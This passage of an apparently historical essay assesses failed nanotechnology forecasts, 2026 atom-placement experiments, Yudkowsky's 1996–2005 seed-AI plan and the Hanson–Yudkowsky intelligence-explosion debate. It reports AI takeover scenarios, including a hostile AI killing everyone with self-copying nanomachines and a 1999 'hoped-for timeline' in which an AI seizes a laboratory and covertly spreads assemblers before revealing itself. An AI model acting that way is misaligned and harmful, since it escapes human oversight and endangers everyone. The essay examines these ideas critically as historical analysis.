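The concern therefore shifted from accidents to what the owners of the factories might do with them. A country with a lead of a few months might multiply its weapons so quickly that its rivals could not catch up. Phoenix thought this could start an arms race or tempt a government to attack before a rival had its own factories. He also thought it would be hard to prevent war by deterrence, as the nuclear powers do, because weapons and defences would keep changing. Small groups might also be able to make weapons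 cheaply. He still expected someone to try to make grey goo eventually, but he thought other dangers would arrive well before it.

### Two official verdicts

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering were studying nanotechnology at the same time. The Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) reported that many participants at one of the two academies' workshops thought self-copying nanorobots were probably physically impossible. The final report in 2004 placed fears of grey goo "in the realm of science fiction". It found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and said that Drexler had "retracted his position".

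As GiveWell pointed out, the verdict rested on little research. The report discussed the subject on only two pages, and its sources were the Drexler-Smalley letters, the paper by Phoenix and Drexler and the opinion of George Whitesides. It repeated the objection about fingers without addressing Drexler's answer, and it described an assembler that could make any object, though Drexler had explicitly denied that one could. "Retracted" was also too strong, since he still thought runaway replicators possible. The report's better objection was that constant bombardment by surrounding molecules would severely limit how accurately a nanomachine could position anything.

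In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a more careful assessment, which Congress had requested. The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but it did not accept them as a forecast. It concluded that the range of possible reactions and their error rates, speed and efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. It compared his work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who described space travel by rocket in 1903. Drexler told GiveWell that leaders of the field in Washington had pressed for a negative conclusion, and that the recommendation for experiments had disappeared from the report's summary.

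The American verdict has aged better, because the quantities it named are the ones that laboratories have since begun to measure.

### Placing atoms by force

In 1990, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms. They slid the atoms into place with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface by moving a needle just above it and measuring the tiny electric current between the two. Sliding atoms across a surface is much easier than building with them, because to build, the needle has to bring an atom or molecule, bond it to the surface and let go.

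Freitas and Merkle founded the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s to do this with diamond. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, found that the group had planned to place atoms, assemble complex structures and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Every publication the group listed was theoretical.

One of its papers simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. titotal compares this to a bricklayer gluing a hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then tearing the hand away in the hope that the brick stays behind. In the simulation, a tool with a germanium tip left the carbon behind in only one attempt out of five, and a silicon version never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. The tools also tended to fuse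 with one another or pull hydrogen off their neighbours.

Moriarty's group at Nottingham began trying the experiments in 2008. After ten months they had a few blurred images of diamond. The needle's tip was hard to repair when it lost its shape, and good diamond surfaces were hard to prepare. They moved to silicon, where they operated an atomic switch by mechanical force. The collaboration gradually ended in the early 2010s.

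In 2026, a team that included Freitas and Merkle, working with CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, finally placed carbon pairs with a germanium-tipped tool, though on silicon. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that they reversed the usual microscope arrangement, using a method the company had described in December 2025. A flat silicon chip replaces the microscope's needle, and the surface below it holds "needles" thousands of times smaller. Each is a single molecule, a cage of atoms on three legs that holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. A worn-out needle no longer matters much because the team moves on to the next molecule.

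A coat of hydrogen keeps the chip's silicon atoms from reacting. The team first uses a voltage to knock off two hydrogen atoms where the carbon should go, then another to remove the iodine cap from the tool. They then set the voltage to zero and move the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, taking a new image after each step. When the carbon touches bare silicon, it bonds. As the team pulls the chip back, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon stays on the chip.

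This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X from nine pairs of carbon atoms. They also added second pairs to pairs already in place, making four-carbon chains that no one had reported before. The hardest step they measured, completing two such chains side by side, succeeded in 27 of 32 attempts.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, reports tests of the same tool on silicon without the hydrogen coat. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. To remove silicon atoms deliberately, the team made a second tool by replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which grips the pair more tightly, and shortening the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvin (−196°C), and the team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern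 by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

These results settle part of the argument of 2003. The reactions take place between surfaces in a vacuum, without enzymes or water, and a simple push and pull can drive them. Smalley thought such a push would usually give the wrong reaction, which was nearly right for bare silicon but wrong for a prepared surface. His "very, very short list" still describes the field fairly well, since the company's tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon and add carbon pairs. He also had a point that the atoms around the reaction must be carefully arranged, since changing the tool's design changed the result completely.

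An assembler is still very far away. At a success rate of 93% per placement, the chance of nine successes in a row is only about one half. Drexler estimated in 1986 that his assembler would need nearly 150 million atoms. To place that many in pairs with an even chance of no mistake, a machine would need an error rate of about one in 100 million placements, several million times lower than that of Cowie and colleagues. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues did remove one stray atom. But the experiments need a high vacuum and extreme cold, and the carbon work took place at 4 kelvin. Nanomachines restricted to such conditions could not consume a forest, and Jones wrote in 2008 that they would have almost no economic importance.

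Other laboratories work on gentler routes. Drexler now prefers to start with "soft" materials such as DNA, which fold themselves into shape in water, and use them to make harder machines later. Jones likes the first step but sees no clear way to the second. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic anniversary article, calls the nanofactory "a long-term goal".

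### Why the dates passed

People who have studied the delay disagree about its cause. Jones mainly blames the science. At the scale of molecules, surfaces attract each other strongly and everything shakes, and he thought enthusiasts had seriously underestimated both effects. He pointed out that scientists had done a great deal of work on surfaces and single molecules since 1992, so lack of attention did not explain the delay. Investors had also funded work on atomic manipulation after the IBM demonstration, and lost interest when the hoped-for advances did not come.

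Drexler blames the lack of progress on disagreement about whether the goal is feasible and how to reach it, which left nobody to coordinate the work. He told GiveWell in 2014 that with agreement and enough money, it would be hard to rule out success within ten years. This prediction was also conditional, and nobody has met its conditions.

Assembler research did lack money, although governments spent heavily on other work called nanotechnology. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that lawmakers in Washington had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind when they discussed the industry's potential, and believed they were investing in it. The 2015 federal budget gave the national nanotechnology programme more than $1.5 billion, but the programme included no focused effort to build assemblers. Jones estimated that the field would advance noticeably with about $150 million over ten years, roughly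 a tenth of what the programme received in 2015 alone.

McCluskey's explanation is that private investors would not wait decades for a product that helps their competitors, and it fits the same facts. The Ottawa company is a partial exception. It gets its money from a Canadian government innovation fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company, has filed patents, and keeps its underlying data private. Its researchers mention molecular electronics and quantum devices as uses for atomic precision, which might give the company something to sell long before a nanofactory.

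The Ottawa results suggest that tools and money mattered a good deal for the first step. Forty-seven people signed the carbon paper, and they had a microscope designed for the job, while the Nottingham group had a standard method and a material that was hard to work with. But the results also support Jones. The team calculated that the two bonds in the carbon tool were so close in strength that theory could not show which would break, so they had to test it. In 1986, when atomic microscopes were only a few years old, more money would have bought more of these tests. Drexler's dates required many discoveries like this to go well, one after another.

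### How the risk was ranked

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might come to a sudden end put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and accidental grey goo, the scenario that had made nanotechnology notorious, several places lower. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford were informally surveyed on the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 5% for nanotechnology weapons, the joint highest with superintelligent AI, and 0.5% for a nanotechnology accident.

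The Open Philanthropy Project's 2015 review was more skeptical of both. Beckstead, who had worked with Drexler at Oxford, spoke with five specialists, including Drexler, Phoenix, Jones and Moriarty. He concluded that the technology did not yet pose a significant risk. Grey goo would need deliberate design, and he was highly uncertain whether anyone could make it or would want to. The specialists thought anyone following the field closely was very unlikely to be surprised, unless a government ran a secret project.

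Two of them made forecasts specific enough to check. Adam Marblestone, who advised the project on science, said in 2014 that grey goo and international instability from molecular manufacturing were extremely unlikely within ten years, and he was right. Moriarty said in the same year that, on an optimistic view, building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom might be possible in about thirty years, or around 2044. The four-atom chains of 2026 are a step towards that.

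### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Nanomachines still appear in discussions of AI as something a hostile superintelligence might invent. In Yudkowsky's best-known version, the AI designs "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air. They spread on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment. Freitas's heat limit hardly applies here, because the machines can kill people without consuming the biosphere.

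titotal traced the phrase to a post by Yudkowsky on Twitter in September 2021 and found no scientific paper that used it. To chemists, "diamondoid" usually means a family of small carbon cages, such as the one inside the Ottawa tool. From the failure of the diamond experiments, titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the existing rate of research, if they were possible at all.

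titotal argued that a superintelligence would still need experiments, even if it worked faster than researchers do now. The equations that govern molecules are too hard to solve exactly, so simulations rely on approximations that somebody has to check in a laboratory. An AI using human laboratories would have to wait while people ordered parts and prepared samples. If it wanted automated laboratories, it would first have to get them built without nanotechnology.

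In the comments, one reader objected that the right question was what a million superintelligences could do in a few years with the help of a cooperative country. This reader guessed about a 50% chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal gave diamondoid between 0 and 10%, and thought it more than 95% likely that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was physically possible. The two nearly agreed about diamondoid and about what physics allows, but disagreed about how much experimental work it would take to build such a thing and how fast an AI could do that work. titotal also doubted that so many superintelligences would exist, or would cooperate.

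Yudkowsky replied that he now mostly spoke of "covalently bonded" bacteria. He argues that the folded proteins in living things are held together by weak forces, which he compares to static cling, and that a designer could use much stronger bonds throughout. titotal objected that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds, and that weak forces are useful to a machine that has to pick things up and put them down again. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, the blogger bhauth added that strength covers several different properties, and that a large diamond crystal resists impact less well than some materials made of proteins. Jones had argued more broadly in 2004 that to outcompete life, a replicator would have to be better adapted to the Earth than the organisms that evolved here, and he would have been "very surprised if we can do better."

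Drexler's comparison of leaves with solar cells suggests the opposite, but it covers only one part of an organism. A solar cell cannot repair itself or make another solar cell, and nobody has built a machine that does everything a bacterium does with better parts. For Yudkowsky's scenario, the machines would only have to survive long enough to kill, which is easier than outperforming bacteria at living in general.

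The 2026 experiments have made one of titotal's points out of date. In 2023 titotal could fairly write that placing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, but three years later a team was doing it more than nine times out of ten. titotal had noted that a new technique might revive the research. The Oak Ridge system also suggests that AI can do some of the slow microscope work. Neither result gives much indication of how long the remaining steps would take, and the AI takeover story does not depend on them, since an engineered virus could replace the nanotechnology. One reader of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, was glad to find that exotic nanotechnology was no longer Yudkowsky's main threat.

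### Scoring both sides

Drexler's predicted dates for the assembler were wrong, and so was the more detailed schedule of the people who tried to build one. Some of his critics also made claims that can be checked.

| Claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nanofactory Collaboration: atoms placed, complex structures assembled and tools running in parallel by 2023 | Failed |
| Nanofactory Collaboration: commercial nanofactories by 2030 | Window open, far behind schedule |
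| Kurzweil: molecular assembly helping to end poverty and disease by the 2020s | Not fulfilled so far |
| Smalley: simple mechanical motion cannot produce precise chemistry | Wrong for a few reactions |
| Smalley: there will be no self-copying mechanical nanobot | Holds so far |
| Marblestone: grey goo extremely unlikely within ten years of 2014 | Fulfilled |
| Drexler: a replicator able to live in the wild could destroy the biosphere | Never tested |

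Smalley's second claim has no deadline, so a later result could refute it, but the passage of time can't confirm it. No one has refuted it in 23 years, partly because very few people have tried.

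## The plan to build self-improving AI before nanotechnology, 1996 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught teenager on the Extropians' email list, assumed that somebody would soon build an assembler, at a time when Drexler's critics were asking whether anyone could. He expected people to use nanotechnology as a weapon almost as soon as they had it. He thought only a machine far more intelligent than people could prevent the catastrophe, so he planned to build that machine first. The Singularity Institute began as the organisation that would carry out the plan.

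In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the Singularity he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

### Why nanotechnology set the deadline

In *Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected researchers to "naively release the information" and someone to reduce the Earth to grey goo, unless the threat of nanotechnology provoked a nuclear war first. As precautions, he suggested that the researchers work in threes, take truth tests and, ideally, keep their equipment on the Moon next to a nuclear weapon. Billy Brown, another member of the list, replied the same day that the people at Foresight had thought hard about avoiding grey goo.

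In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". Garfinkel (2022) quotes the essay at length in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Yudkowsky knew of a trend line that reached atomic precision around 2035, and believed that Drexler's current figure was 2013. Laboratories could already make any DNA sequence and turn it into a protein, and atomic probes could place single atoms, so he concluded that the main thing missing was information. He thought just "100K of information from the future" could describe a protein that would build a device that would give people nanotechnology overnight.

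The argument depends on the mistaken assumption that a short design is easy to find. Later work on placing carbon atoms showed that a short file can take decades of experiments to write.

Yudkowsky (1999) explained his reasoning most fully in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he revised in 2000. By then he considered war with nanotechnological weapons far more likely than grey goo. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He imagined powerful organisations rushing to develop military uses of nanotechnology and then turning to blackmail or attack, though he admitted he found it hard to picture the descent into chaos in detail.

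To see which technology would come first, he estimated the year each would arrive if work continued at the existing pace and none of the others arrived first to speed it up. He labelled these dates "CRNS", for "Current Rate No Singularity", and put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and the uploading of human minds into computers at 2040. For AI to come first, someone had to bring it forward by about ten years, which he thought possible because AI was easy to invest in. He considered uploading too far behind. In a message of September 1999, he explained the 2020 date less formally as the time AI researchers would need to "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things.

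The plan's best-known dates come from this document. Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for a smarter-than-human AI and preferred 2005, but he wrote that this was "not the most likely date", only the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. He joked that his own schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". It is therefore a mistake to quote 2005 or 2010 from this document as his prediction for AI, because the dates were deadlines based on a forecast about nanotechnology.

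### Eurisko, Flare and the road to a seed AI

Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Eurisko applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, both to problems and to other heuristics, so it could improve its own rules. It had produced promising results in areas from game-playing to computer chip design. Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI and the only attempt anyone had made at a true artificial mind. He found this "oddly comforting", because it meant there was no long history of failure. But he reached that conclusion by setting aside nearly everything else the field had tried.

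The plan began with Flare, a new programming language. Flare would store programs, their data and their state while running in XML, a text format that makes it easy to attach labels, so an AI could add notes to a program about what each part was for. Yudkowsky had half a megabyte of design notes but no finished design, and he admitted to "aggravated vaporware".

The next step was Aicore, a free AI system that volunteers would help to write. It would supply general reasoning, and programmers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash flow or chess. It would first help people write and debug software. Businesses would adopt it to save money, and an industry would grow around it, with thousands of programmers improving it. Later versions would translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code, so the AI could read and optimise all of its own code. Yudkowsky doubted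 that this alone would be enough, because such a system might be capable of "all kinds of coding tricks" but not of scientific research.

He hoped to release Flare within a year and to have a substantial number of Aicore users after four, which left six years for everything else. He called all these times wild guesses. He thought the institute could start with about $100,000 but would need between $100 million and $1 billion to be confident of finishing.

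Parts of this turned out to be right. AI systems do now help people write and debug software, and he described a later stage in which most programmers would tell an AI what they wanted in ordinary language, though he wasn't sure it would happen. He was wrong about how such systems would be built. He expected a mind to need "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding", and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware or knowledge would be enough. Today's leading systems learn from huge amounts of data and use a lot of hardware to do it.

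### The final ascent

The last stage was Elisson, a seed AI that would understand every part of its own design, including the reasons behind it. Its programmers would give it "better thinking" as a goal. When it began to show flashes of real creativity and reached the limits of its hardware, the institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for a few days, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars.

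Yudkowsky saw very little chance that Elisson would stop at human level, because he expected recursive self-improvement to carry it further. He also cited the "historical fact" that modern humans are better computer programmers than Neanderthals, although nobody could have observed this, since Neanderthals died out long before computers existed. He inferred from it that programming ability rises sharply around human intelligence.

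The AI would then need a way to act on the world, so he wanted a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a protein synthesiser. He expected a superintelligence to develop full molecular nanotechnology from this equipment in "a couple of days", or at most a couple of weeks, but added that he was no expert and might be "totally off base". In his plan, assemblers would spread quietly around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots, and then the AI would reveal itself and people would stop dying.

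Yudkowsky (1999), in *The next 100 months*, gave a timetable for this. At nine in the morning on 8 January 2008, the AI gets past its last bottleneck. By ten it has taken control of the laboratory, by eleven assemblers are multiplying throughout the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity arrives everywhere with "No time to panic." He called this his "hoped-for timeline", so it isn't a forecast, but it shows how fast he thought these events could happen. The physics is doubtful, because the assemblers would have to travel at more than five times the speed of sound to reach the far side of the Earth between eleven and two. Freitas estimated that ordinary winds would take about a month.

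The plan also covered the case in which nanotechnology came first. In that case, the first priority was the survival of the species, and Yudkowsky proposed designing self-sufficient space stations in advance so that people could launch them soon after the breakthrough. He thought the most effective preparation was to write a "brute-force" seed AI beforehand, which would make up for its stupidity with the enormous computing power of molecular computers. He cited as a precedent Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. By his figures, it examined two billion moves a second and Kasparov examined two. He also wanted to store the knowledge of AI in Australia, or in a time capsule that could last a thousand years, in case of nuclear war.

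### The argument with Hanson, September 1998

The plan depended on AI rising suddenly from human-level to superhuman, an idea Yudkowsky had already had to defend. The Extropian philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and trying to answer it led him to write his first design for a seed AI.

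Hanson took More's side on the Extropians' list. In a message of 8 September 1998, he argued that people had been improving their own abilities for a hundred thousand years, and he drew three lessons from this. People make the easiest large improvements first, which offsets the advantage of being smarter later. The whole economy improves together, rather than any single creature improving itself alone. Easy large improvements are very rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy large improvements.

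The same day, Yudkowsky replied that analogies were no guide because nothing in nature improves its own intelligence. His evidence was, in effect, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". He expected a seed AI to progress by "sharp snaps and bottlenecks", because each gain in intelligence either enables another gain large enough to keep the process going or doesn't.

If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to another k times as large, the total improvement has no limit when k is 1 or more. When k is 0.5, the total is only twice the first improvement, and when k is 0.9, it is ten times the first. Yudkowsky thought that k would rarely be close to 1, so an AI would either stall or improve rapidly. Hanson's objection implies that k falls as the AI uses up the easy improvements. Nobody could measure k because no such AI existed, and this calculation doesn't show how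 long each step would take.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, used Yudkowsky's own examples to argue against him. He wrote that if AI had advanced through half a dozen big insights, someone could write them on a single page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good as an expert. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that researchers had already found most of the big wins and now had to collect great numbers of small facts, which he was doing in a project called Cyc. Hanson also argued that past breakthroughs had raised the growth rate without causing a sudden jump in level. The number of early modern humans, for example, did not increase a hundredfold in a few years. He concluded that history was "far from support" for stories of "AI gods in a few weeks".

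Yudkowsky stated the insights behind five AI systems in one sentence each. He said that the essential insight of general relativity fits into two sentences but takes years to understand. That answers Hanson's test, but in saying it he also conceded that a big insight is of little use without a great deal of background. On Eurisko, he said that "Lenat's wrong", because Cyc had failed all its major goals. He then listed the stages he expected a seed AI to go through, inserting "Begin guesses" before the sudden leap far beyond human ability.

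A week later Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person on the list willing to defend explosive growth, and asked him to state his theory concisely and say what evidence could support it. Yudkowsky replied that he was not alone, naming Drexler and Moravec. Vinge, who also took part, thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, though he called it foolish to bet. When Hanson explained again that an AI would make the easiest improvements first, Yudkowsky welcomed it as "the kind of argument I wanted to hear", but the next day Hanson complained that they were going in circles.

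Hanson drew his analogies from processes that had already happened, but none of them involved a mind that could rewrite itself. Yudkowsky modeled such a mind, basing the model on his own unbuilt design. His claim was conditional and remains untested.

### Scoring the dates

According to the *Eliezer Yudkowsky* entry in the archive Boys Who Cried AI, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a "greater than 70% chance" of arriving between 2003 and 2015. His own writings of the time give different odds. A message of March 1999 quotes his estimate that humanity had at most a 30% chance "of making it". He expected a war with nanoweapons before 2015, with 2003 as the earliest possible date. The dates match the archive's, and a 30% chance of survival leaves a 70% chance of failure. But the 30% estimate has no deadline and isn't about when nanotechnology would arrive, so the message doesn't support the archive's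 wording.

*The Plan to Singularity* does give odds for nanotechnology's arrival: 95% for 2002 to 2020, 65% for 2007 to 2015, and an even chance by 2012. The Brier formula applies directly to these odds. The first scores 0.90, much worse than the 0.49 that the 70% forecast would have scored. The two penalties in the table concern the same event, so they count one error twice.

| Written | Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
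|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Singularity or destruction by 2025, or 2040 at the latest | 2025 missed, outer limit still open |
| March 1999 | War with nanoweapons before 2015 | Failed |
| March 1999 | A seed AI becomes superhuman in 2020, as the "most realistic" date | Failed |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology no later than 2010 | Failed |
| 1999–2000 | Nanotechnology between 2002 and 2020 (95%) | Failed, penalty 0.90 |
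| 1999–2000 | Nanotechnology between 2007 and 2015 (65%) | Failed, penalty 0.42 |
| 2000–2001 | The institute's own AI becomes superhuman between 2005 and 2020 | Failed |

Yudkowsky based these dates on a magazine article in which Drexler predicted nanotechnology for 2015, and adjusted them using other experts' guesses. He later moved his midpoint up to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large investments. The investments were real, but hardly any of the money went towards assemblers. He therefore repeated Drexler's mistake with more confidence, and the two forecasts should not count as independent errors.

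The last forecast in the table comes from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped found in July 2000. In its introduction, usually dated 2001 but online by October 2000, the institute predicted that its AI would probably become superhuman around 2008 or 2010, but called the date "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. That October, a critic on the Extropians' list objected that naming any date was foolish, since an intelligence explosion might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. As with Vinge's window, nobody can compute an exact penalty for this forecast, because the institute gave no numerical probability.

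By then the institute had dropped much of the original plan. It no longer thought it needed volunteers or a new industry, and intended to build the seed AI with a small private team. The work produced several documents but no seed AI. The 2001 introduction to Flare said the language would solve problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yudkowsky also wrote *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long design for a mind, and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a later theory. Garfinkel, who had skimmed the first and not properly read the second, knew of no promising later work that built on the design.

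Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote most of this, and he published it where anyone could check it. He has since disowned it, and his website told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". His defenders reasonably say that few people would want to be judged by their opinions at that age. The failed forecasts still belong in his record, but they are weak evidence about how he reasoned twenty years later.

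In a later essay, Yudkowsky wrote that it was unfair to expect probabilities from a forecaster in 1999, when almost nobody gave them. This part of the defence is less convincing, because he had given probabilities himself. *The Plan to Singularity* says that people should express beliefs "in curves and probabilities, not scalars and certainties", and its curve for nanotechnology left at most a 5% chance that the technology would arrive after 2020.

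### From building AI to warning about it

In 1999 Yudkowsky worried more about timid colleagues than about a hostile AI. In his "nightmare scenario", the institute had a seed AI ready to run, but the board of directors lost their nerve or insisted on "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules for obedient robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He counted "not meddling with the seed AI" among the risks that a mature person would accept. He wanted the more advanced versions of Aicore to have a safe system of goals, but he devoted far more of the plan to building the AI than to making sure it would be kind.

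The institute took the question more seriously in its 2000 introduction. It said that its AI would be friendly to humanity because of how its members proposed to design it, and that the institute would not exist if they thought otherwise. In a December 2004 message, Yudkowsky said that he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

After this change of mind, he still expected the takeover to be just as fast, but the speed was now a danger instead of an advantage. A superintelligence that is bound to be benevolent should take over in an afternoon, before anyone can interfere, but if its benevolence depends on getting a difficult design exactly right, an afternoon is too short to correct a mistake. In 1999 he had imagined the quiet spread of assemblers as a rescue. In his later "diamondoid bacteria" story, a hostile AI uses the same method to kill everyone.

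In 2005 the institute had not yet given up building AI, and Yudkowsky was still describing the kind of programmers he would need. He believed a new theory would let the project manage with fewer people, though they would "have to be brilliant". By 2010 he and his colleagues were writing for the institute about catastrophic risk, and no longer gave a date. Garfinkel notes that in writing about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky has mainly discussed why he took so long to see the danger of an AI with the wrong goals, and has said much less about why his dates were wrong. Yudkowsky continued to believe in a sudden takeoff, and defended the idea against Hanson again in 2008.

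## The argument that one AI could outgrow the world in weeks or hours, 2008 to 2014

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their 1998 argument on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. They wrote most of the posts between June and December 2008, and in June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI published both exchanges as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

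Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. According to a summary by Kaj Sotala in the book, Hanson put the chance below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%. These figures do not show how far apart they were, since "above 10%" could mean 11% or 90%.

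Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a small team, much like the AI projects of the time, combines published research with a few deep insights of its own and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves mainly by its own efforts and becomes strong enough to take over the world within weeks or hours. When an audience member at Jane Street asked whether the team would really release nothing until then, Yudkowsky's joking reply implied that it would work in secret.

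### Why a self-improving AI might break with old trends

Natural selection produced the human brain, people used their brains to develop science, and they use scientific knowledge to build things like bridges. Yudkowsky pointed out that improvements at the later stages of this chain had almost never led to improvements in the earliest ones. For example, the inventor of Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs based on evidence, still had to think with an ordinary brain.

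A self-improving AI would use what it invents to improve its own thinking. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. For a person, this is an ordinary engineering problem. But an AI that stores its own memories the old way can install the new method in itself, and it will then think better about the next problem.

Feedback of this kind can have a modest effect. A $100 bond that pays 10% a year earns $100 over ten years if the owner spends the interest, and $159 if the owner reinvests it. Yudkowsky expected a much stronger effect once the researchers themselves became faster. In a simplified version of his example, human researchers double the speed of computer chips every two years. If the researchers were minds running on the latest chips, the second doubling would take one year, the third six months, and so on, and the speed would grow without limit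 before four years had passed. He claimed only that it would be odd for speeds to keep doubling every two years, not that they would literally become infinite.

Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that anyone can get infinite growth by choosing two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. Real economies contain many such loops, which together usually produce steady exponential growth.

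Yudkowsky accepted that self-improvement could fail. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, but it gets slightly faster once and then has nothing left to improve. Lenat's program Eurisko also ran out of useful changes. As he had in 1998, Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up", because its progress would stay at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate.

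Economic growth is an awkward counterexample, because it has stayed at such a pace for decades despite its feedback loops. Yudkowsky could answer that those loops all depend on human brains, which have not become faster.

### The uranium pile

In 1998 Yudkowsky asked whether each improvement would lead to another at least as large. He later compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a technical report for MIRI, works through the comparison in detail. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

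Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction on 2 December 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. With a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. The team shut it down after 28 minutes, which was enough time for 14 doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase.

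About 0.6% of the neutrons came later than the rest, from the decay of the fragments of split atoms. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have faded. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Unlike the 1998 argument, the comparison separates the size of each return from the delay before it arrives. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would be like a pile that depends on delayed neutrons, but one that could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on existing computers, would get its returns almost at once.

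Yudkowsky wrote that he was not arguing by analogy. Fermi's pile shows that a process can behave very differently on either side of a threshold, but it is not evidence that intelligence has one. Fermi could predict which layer would make the pile critical because he understood uranium, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understood thinking well enough to do a similar calculation.

### Chimpanzees, genes and clock speeds

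Yudkowsky took his evidence about intelligence itself from human evolution. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have nearly all the same brain areas, and our brains are only about four times as large. Yet chimpanzees do no science, and four of them together cannot do the work of one person. He inferred that a fairly small change in design can produce an enormous change in ability.

He also argued that evolution had not met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans had not taken ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He saw no reason for the difficulty to rise steeply just above the human level, since human thinking has many obvious flaws. He thought that correcting them, and spending less time on false leads, might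 speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold.

Hanson did not see how visible flaws implied easy improvements. A person may see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to build a car.

In 2011 Yudkowsky also argued from the size of the genome that the brain's design must be simple compared with the Windows Vista operating system. Human DNA contains about 750 megabytes of information, and he considered at least 90% of it junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes for the whole body. From this, and from his reading in cognitive science, he guessed that building an AI would take about ten more insights as large as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect. He was sure it would take more than one and fewer than a thousand.

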